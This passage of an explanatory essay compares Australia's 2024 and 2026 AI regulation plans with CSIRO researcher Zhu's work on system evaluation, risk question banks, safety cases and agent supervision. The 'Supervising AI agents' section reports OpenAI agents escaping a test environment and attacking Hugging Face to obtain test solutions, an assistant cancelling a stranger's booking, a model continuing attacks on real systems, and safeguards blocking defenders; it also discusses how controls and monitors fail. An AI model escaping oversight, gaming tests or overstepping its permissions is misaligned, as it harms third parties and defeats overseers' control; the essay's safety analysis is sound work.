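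| Reporting of incidents | From deployers to developers | From AI companies to the government |
| Protection for individuals | Notice that AI is involved, and a way to complain | None among the six duties |
| Enforcement | Existing regulators or a new one, depending on the legal option | A new regulator |

The 2026 plan is stronger on incident reporting. The 2024 paper noted that the EU makes developers of the riskiest general-purpose models report serious incidents to a public authority, but did not propose the same for Australia. Its proposals would have required OpenAI to test its model for dangerous abilities and keep records, but apparently not to tell the government promptly about the Medicare breach. The new duty still may not go far enough. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, but So's list of the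 six duties mentions only cybersecurity incidents.

Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the supply chain for frontier AI. Arabia wanted to attract the computing used for training and saw Australia's copyright licensing rules as the main obstacle. The legislation might work against that aim because it is also meant to protect copyright.

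The 2026 duties would protect job applicants much less than the 2024 plan would have. Under that plan, an employer using software to rank applicants would have had to tell them about it, test it for bias and let them challenge the result. The six new duties would not apply to that employer. Any new protection would have to come from the promised work on privacy and workplace safety, or from the workplace part of the AI standards.

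## What Zhu says about making AI systems safe

There is no known public comment by Zhu on either 2024 document in talks, interviews, articles or parliamentary evidence. CSIRO's witnesses at that year's Senate inquiry into AI were Stela Solar and Stefan Hajkowicz (Australian Senate, 2024). But Zhu has published a good deal on the same problems, including how to test an AI product, assess its risks and keep people in control of it. Zhu wrote most of this work with colleagues, so many of the ideas are theirs as well.

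Much of what Zhu says about AI safety rests on the claim that it depends on the whole system and not on the AI model alone. The system includes the model's data, the ordinary software around it, the tools it can use, its safeguards and the people who work with it.

### Testing the whole system

In April 2024, five months before the government released its documents, Zhu published a framework for system-level evaluation with Xia, Qinghua Lu and Zhenchang Xing. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* gives the example of a self-driving car that has to park. The car's object-recognition model may do well in its own tests, but the car also has to steer precisely and avoid obstacles.

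Suppose the model correctly spots a low post behind the car, but the software that passes this information to the brakes is half a second late. At 5 km/h the car travels another 70 centimetres and hits the post. The model's accuracy score is still perfect, and no test of the model alone could have found the fault, which is in the software connecting it to the brakes.

The framework first defines its terms, because AI researchers, software engineers and policy specialists use the same words differently. AI researchers usually use "validation" to mean checking a newly trained model on a separate set of data. Xia and Zhu use it to mean checking that a system does what its users need, and "verification" to mean checking that it meets its written requirements. A car that stops within the distance its designers specified would pass verification, but it would fail validation if real parking spaces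 were tighter than the designers assumed. "Testing" means running the system. "Evaluation" covers all of these, as well as risk assessment, which deals with possible harms, and impact assessment, which deals with wider and longer-term effects on people and society.

Xia and Zhu then divide evaluation into two levels. At the component level, developers check the data for errors, gaps, bias and privacy problems, and test the ordinary software in the usual way. They check a model built for one task for accuracy, robustness, security and fairness. A general-purpose model also needs a capability evaluation, which looks for abilities that nobody planned, including dangerous ones. Technical safeguards get their own checks, such as whether they still work in a different product and whether users can understand them. (Engineers call these safeguards "guardrails" too, in a different sense from the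 government's.)

At the system level, the tests check whether the finished product works correctly and whether people can use and maintain it. For general-purpose AI, they also check how tools, safeguards and users change what the model can do. For example, giving a text-only chatbot access to a computer can let it delete someone's files.

The framework also assigns evaluations to stages of a system's life and to the parties involved, from the company that builds the model to the people its decisions affect. Xia and Zhu were concerned that developers often test their products internally, without the deployers, who may know much more about where the products will run.

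The psychologist Carolyn Semmler reached a similar view. In comments that Scimex collected in September 2024, Semmler welcomed the mandatory guardrails but warned that some risks appear only when people use a system at work, such as in a hospital or law practice, and that model performance alone cannot predict them.

Xia and Zhu's paper is an outline and includes no experiments. They call the connections between AI and non-AI components critical but don't explain how to test them. This omission is awkward in an argument about whole systems, because the late braking signal is a fault in one of these connections.

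The National AI Centre's glossary probably based its definition of "evaluation" on this paper. Testing has become harder since 2024 because AI agents now carry out long tasks in which an early mistake can affect every later step. According to *Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum*, an academic researcher pointed out at a Sydney forum in July 2026 that most benchmarks still score answers to single prompts. The talk did not include a way to test whole tasks.

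### The Question Bank

A second Data61 project tried to turn general principles into questions that a company could answer. Zhu and seven co-authors published the results in August 2024 in *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024).

The team reviewed 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk and chose five to work from. The five were the American NIST framework, the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI, Canada's algorithmic impact assessment, the New South Wales government's assurance framework and Microsoft's impact assessment guide. The team extracted 382 questions from them and merged similar ones to get 293. After trials and further revision, the question bank had 245 questions in 26 risk categories. By then it also included material from the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001.

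The questions have three levels, so that broad answers depend on detailed ones. An executive might say whether the company checks its systems for bias, while a developer says which groups it compared and how. If the executive says yes but the developer can't name any groups, the company has found a problem it would have missed from either answer alone.

In 2023 the team tried an early version of the question bank on eight AI projects. It prepared three to five questions for each of Australia's eight AI ethics principles and scheduled a 90-minute interview with each project. Interviewers who asked all of the questions, at least 24, would have had less than four minutes for each and little time to examine evidence. The second trial was part of a study that helped investors assess companies' use of AI. It involved 28 companies, and the team tailored five to ten questions for the interviews.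 The trials could show whether people found the questions usable, and the team revised the bank in response, but they were not designed to measure whether companies that used the questions had fewer accidents or complaints.

Lee and colleagues warned that yes/no questions "risk fostering a checkbox mentality". A company could truthfully say it had a test plan even if the plan was poor. They proposed asking for evidence with each answer, considering its quality, and using the detailed answers as a rough measure for the broader ones. This should help, but someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. If the company decides for itself, much of what Ong disliked about letting businesses assess their own risks remains.

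### Safety cases

By January 2026 Zhu and several of the same colleagues were working on a more demanding method, the safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers already write safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), on which Zhu is the second of seven authors, describes how to build them for AI systems.

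A safety case consists of a claim that could be true or false, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Lee and colleagues try out their method on an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. An agency using such a system might claim that the system scores bids at least as reliably as officials do, and offer its scores on past tenders as evidence. The argument would have to explain why past tenders are a good guide to future ones, and why the officials are a suitable standard of comparison. If the officials had favoured large firms, a system that was "no worse" could go on favouring them. If asked only whether it had tested the system, the agency could truthfully answer "yes" without revealing any of this.

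Lee and colleagues give three main reasons why traditional safety cases do not suit AI. Aircraft engineers specify what a control system should do before they build it, while AI developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training. There is often no agreed right answer to test against, so the safety case has to rely on comparisons. Many organisations also depend on another company's model, which that company may update without telling them, so a safety case written for an earlier version may no longer apply.

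Their answer is to keep revising the case. They propose one software tool that updates it after each round of design or testing, a second that helps a government body or accredited third party check it, and a registry that stores approved cases and shares them between agencies. The checking tool would serve much the same purpose as the conformity assessment in the proposals paper. The government has dropped that requirement, so most companies would be checked only if they volunteered.

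Lee and colleagues mention that the checking tool could compare a case with "the Australian AI Safety Standard", presumably the Voluntary Standard. They don't give an opinion of the standard, which the National AI Centre had replaced about three months earlier.

### Supervising AI agents

Zhu's clearest statement under a sole byline is *The decades‑old ‘AI alignment problem’ has finally become a reality*, an article on the problem of getting AI to do what people actually want. The article came from The Conversation, and CSIRO's version is dated 17 August 2026. CSIRO's *AI Alignment* page also reprints it.

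Zhu bases the argument on recent incidents. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which they had inferred might hold the solutions to their test problems. In a more ordinary case, an Australian who had asked a personal AI assistant to book gym classes told it to move them up a waitlist, and it cancelled somebody else's reservation.

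Zhu writes that more rules would help, but that nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find, and that a rule works only if the agent understands when it applies. In one evaluation, Anthropic told its agents that they were in a simulation but had mistakenly given them access to real systems. One model noticed evidence that it might be on the open internet, reasoned that this could still be part of the exercise, and carried on attacking. The opposite mistake is also possible. When Hugging Face tried to use AI models to investigate the attack on its systems, the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests.

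One possible answer is Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", a supervisory system that would estimate the consequences of an agent's plan before the agent acts. Zhu sees the appeal, because it is much easier to spot a problem in a plan, such as cancelling a stranger's booking, than to think of it in advance. But the supervisor can also be wrong. CSIRO therefore wants to combine AI supervisors with software rules, cybersecurity controls, monitoring, reversible actions and human approval for critical steps. For the gym assistant, this might mean a rule against changing other people's bookings, a request for approval before any cancellation and a way to restore a cancelled place. Zhu adds that CSIRO is working with the Australian AI Safety Institute on one aspect of the problem, but he does not say which.

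The most serious objection to this approach is that a capable model may get past the controls around it, as OpenAI's agents did when they left their testing environment. On this view, it is safest to focus on the model and the company that trains it. Noetel made a similar argument in 2024, when he wanted regulation to encourage developers to make their products "safe by design".

Zhu replies that safety should not depend on any single control, including the model's own good behaviour. Suppose three controls each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three. But if they tend to miss the same actions, perhaps because the supervisor runs on the same model as the agent, as many as one in ten could get through. The approach therefore depends on how independent the controls are, and the article does not explain how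 to measure that. Still, the Anthropic case shows that work on the model is not enough either, because the company itself had given its agents false information about where they were. Controls around a model are worth having, but they seem a poor substitute for a safer model.

Zhu also suggests that organisations and countries may need to run the supervision themselves instead of relying on an overseas AI provider. That would give Australia the power to stop a system, though not to repair a model that a foreign company owns.

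### What people still need to understand

Human approval is of little use if the person approving cannot follow the plan. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, November 2026) considers a harder case, in which AI produces and checks results so well that people are no longer needed to catch its mistakes. OpenAI's release of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts the month before prompted the paper.

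Zhu and colleagues argue that people would still need to understand the results in order to work out what they want, act effectively, make decisions together and satisfy their curiosity. They define understanding as a grasp of a subject that is accurate and connected enough to reason with and revise. The right level depends on the person's role, so a materials scientist and a community representative need to know different things about the same technology. A correct answer or a feeling of confidence does not prove that someone understands.

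Designers would therefore decide at the start who needs to understand what, and build the system accordingly. Zhu and colleagues examine two hypothetical cases. In the first, a government uses AI to plan public investment, and the system might produce separate plans for different goals, such as lower cost or wider access, so that people can compare them before choosing. The second is an energy technology discovered by AI. The researchers acknowledge that the cases illustrate the approach but do not show that it works. They also acknowledge that learning takes time and money, and that people with less education or expert support could be left out.

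In the paper, Zhu and colleagues argue that a person who is accountable for a decision needs access to the evidence, the authority to act and enough understanding for the job. Without real control, that person may just take the blame for what the machine did. Zhu and colleagues would keep operational controls, so the paper adds to the August article's case for human approval.

### Comparison with the guardrails

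Zhu's work matches the Voluntary Standard on many points, but this does not show that Zhu wrote any of it. For example, Xia and Zhu define an "AI producer" in nearly the same words that the Voluntary Standard uses for a developer, but they took their definition from an international standard published in 2022. The Question Bank and the Voluntary Standard also share two major sources, NIST and ISO/IEC 42001. Two groups using this material independently could easily have come up with similar advice.

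The agreement is closest on guardrail 4, because its tests cover the whole system as well as the model. A safety case would need a fuller explanation of the test results. ManufaxCo, for example, would have to argue that a warehouse is acceptably safe even though its detector may miss nearly one hazard in ten. It might argue that workers and barriers provide other protection.

To manage risk, organisations following guardrail 2 or the Question Bank examine each system for possible harm. But a company can't reassess a system after a change it doesn't know about, such as a supplier's update to the model. Lee and colleagues' safety case would include new monitoring results as they arrived, which might reveal the effects of an unannounced update.

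Zhu's article is more concrete about human control than guardrail 5 because it describes reversible actions and approval for critical steps. It also raises the question of national control, which the guardrail does not. The November paper goes further and says people's understanding is valuable even when they have no errors to correct.

Xia and Zhu want developers and deployers to share what they know about a system, as Guardrail 8 recommends. A safety case could require more openness than the guardrail does, because an outside body checking the case would have to verify the evidence. A supplier might need to show that body commercially sensitive details it keeps from customers.

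The government's documents cover legal matters and rights that this research mostly does not address, such as privacy law and ways to challenge a decision. The Question Bank includes contestability among its eight principles, but putting a question in a risk assessment does not give anyone a right to an answer. Zhu and colleagues accept that helping people understand a system cannot "settle legal liability". Their methods could help an employer find out whether its recruitment software treats men and women alike, but could not oblige the employer to tell a rejected applicant that it had used the software or to reconsider the decision.
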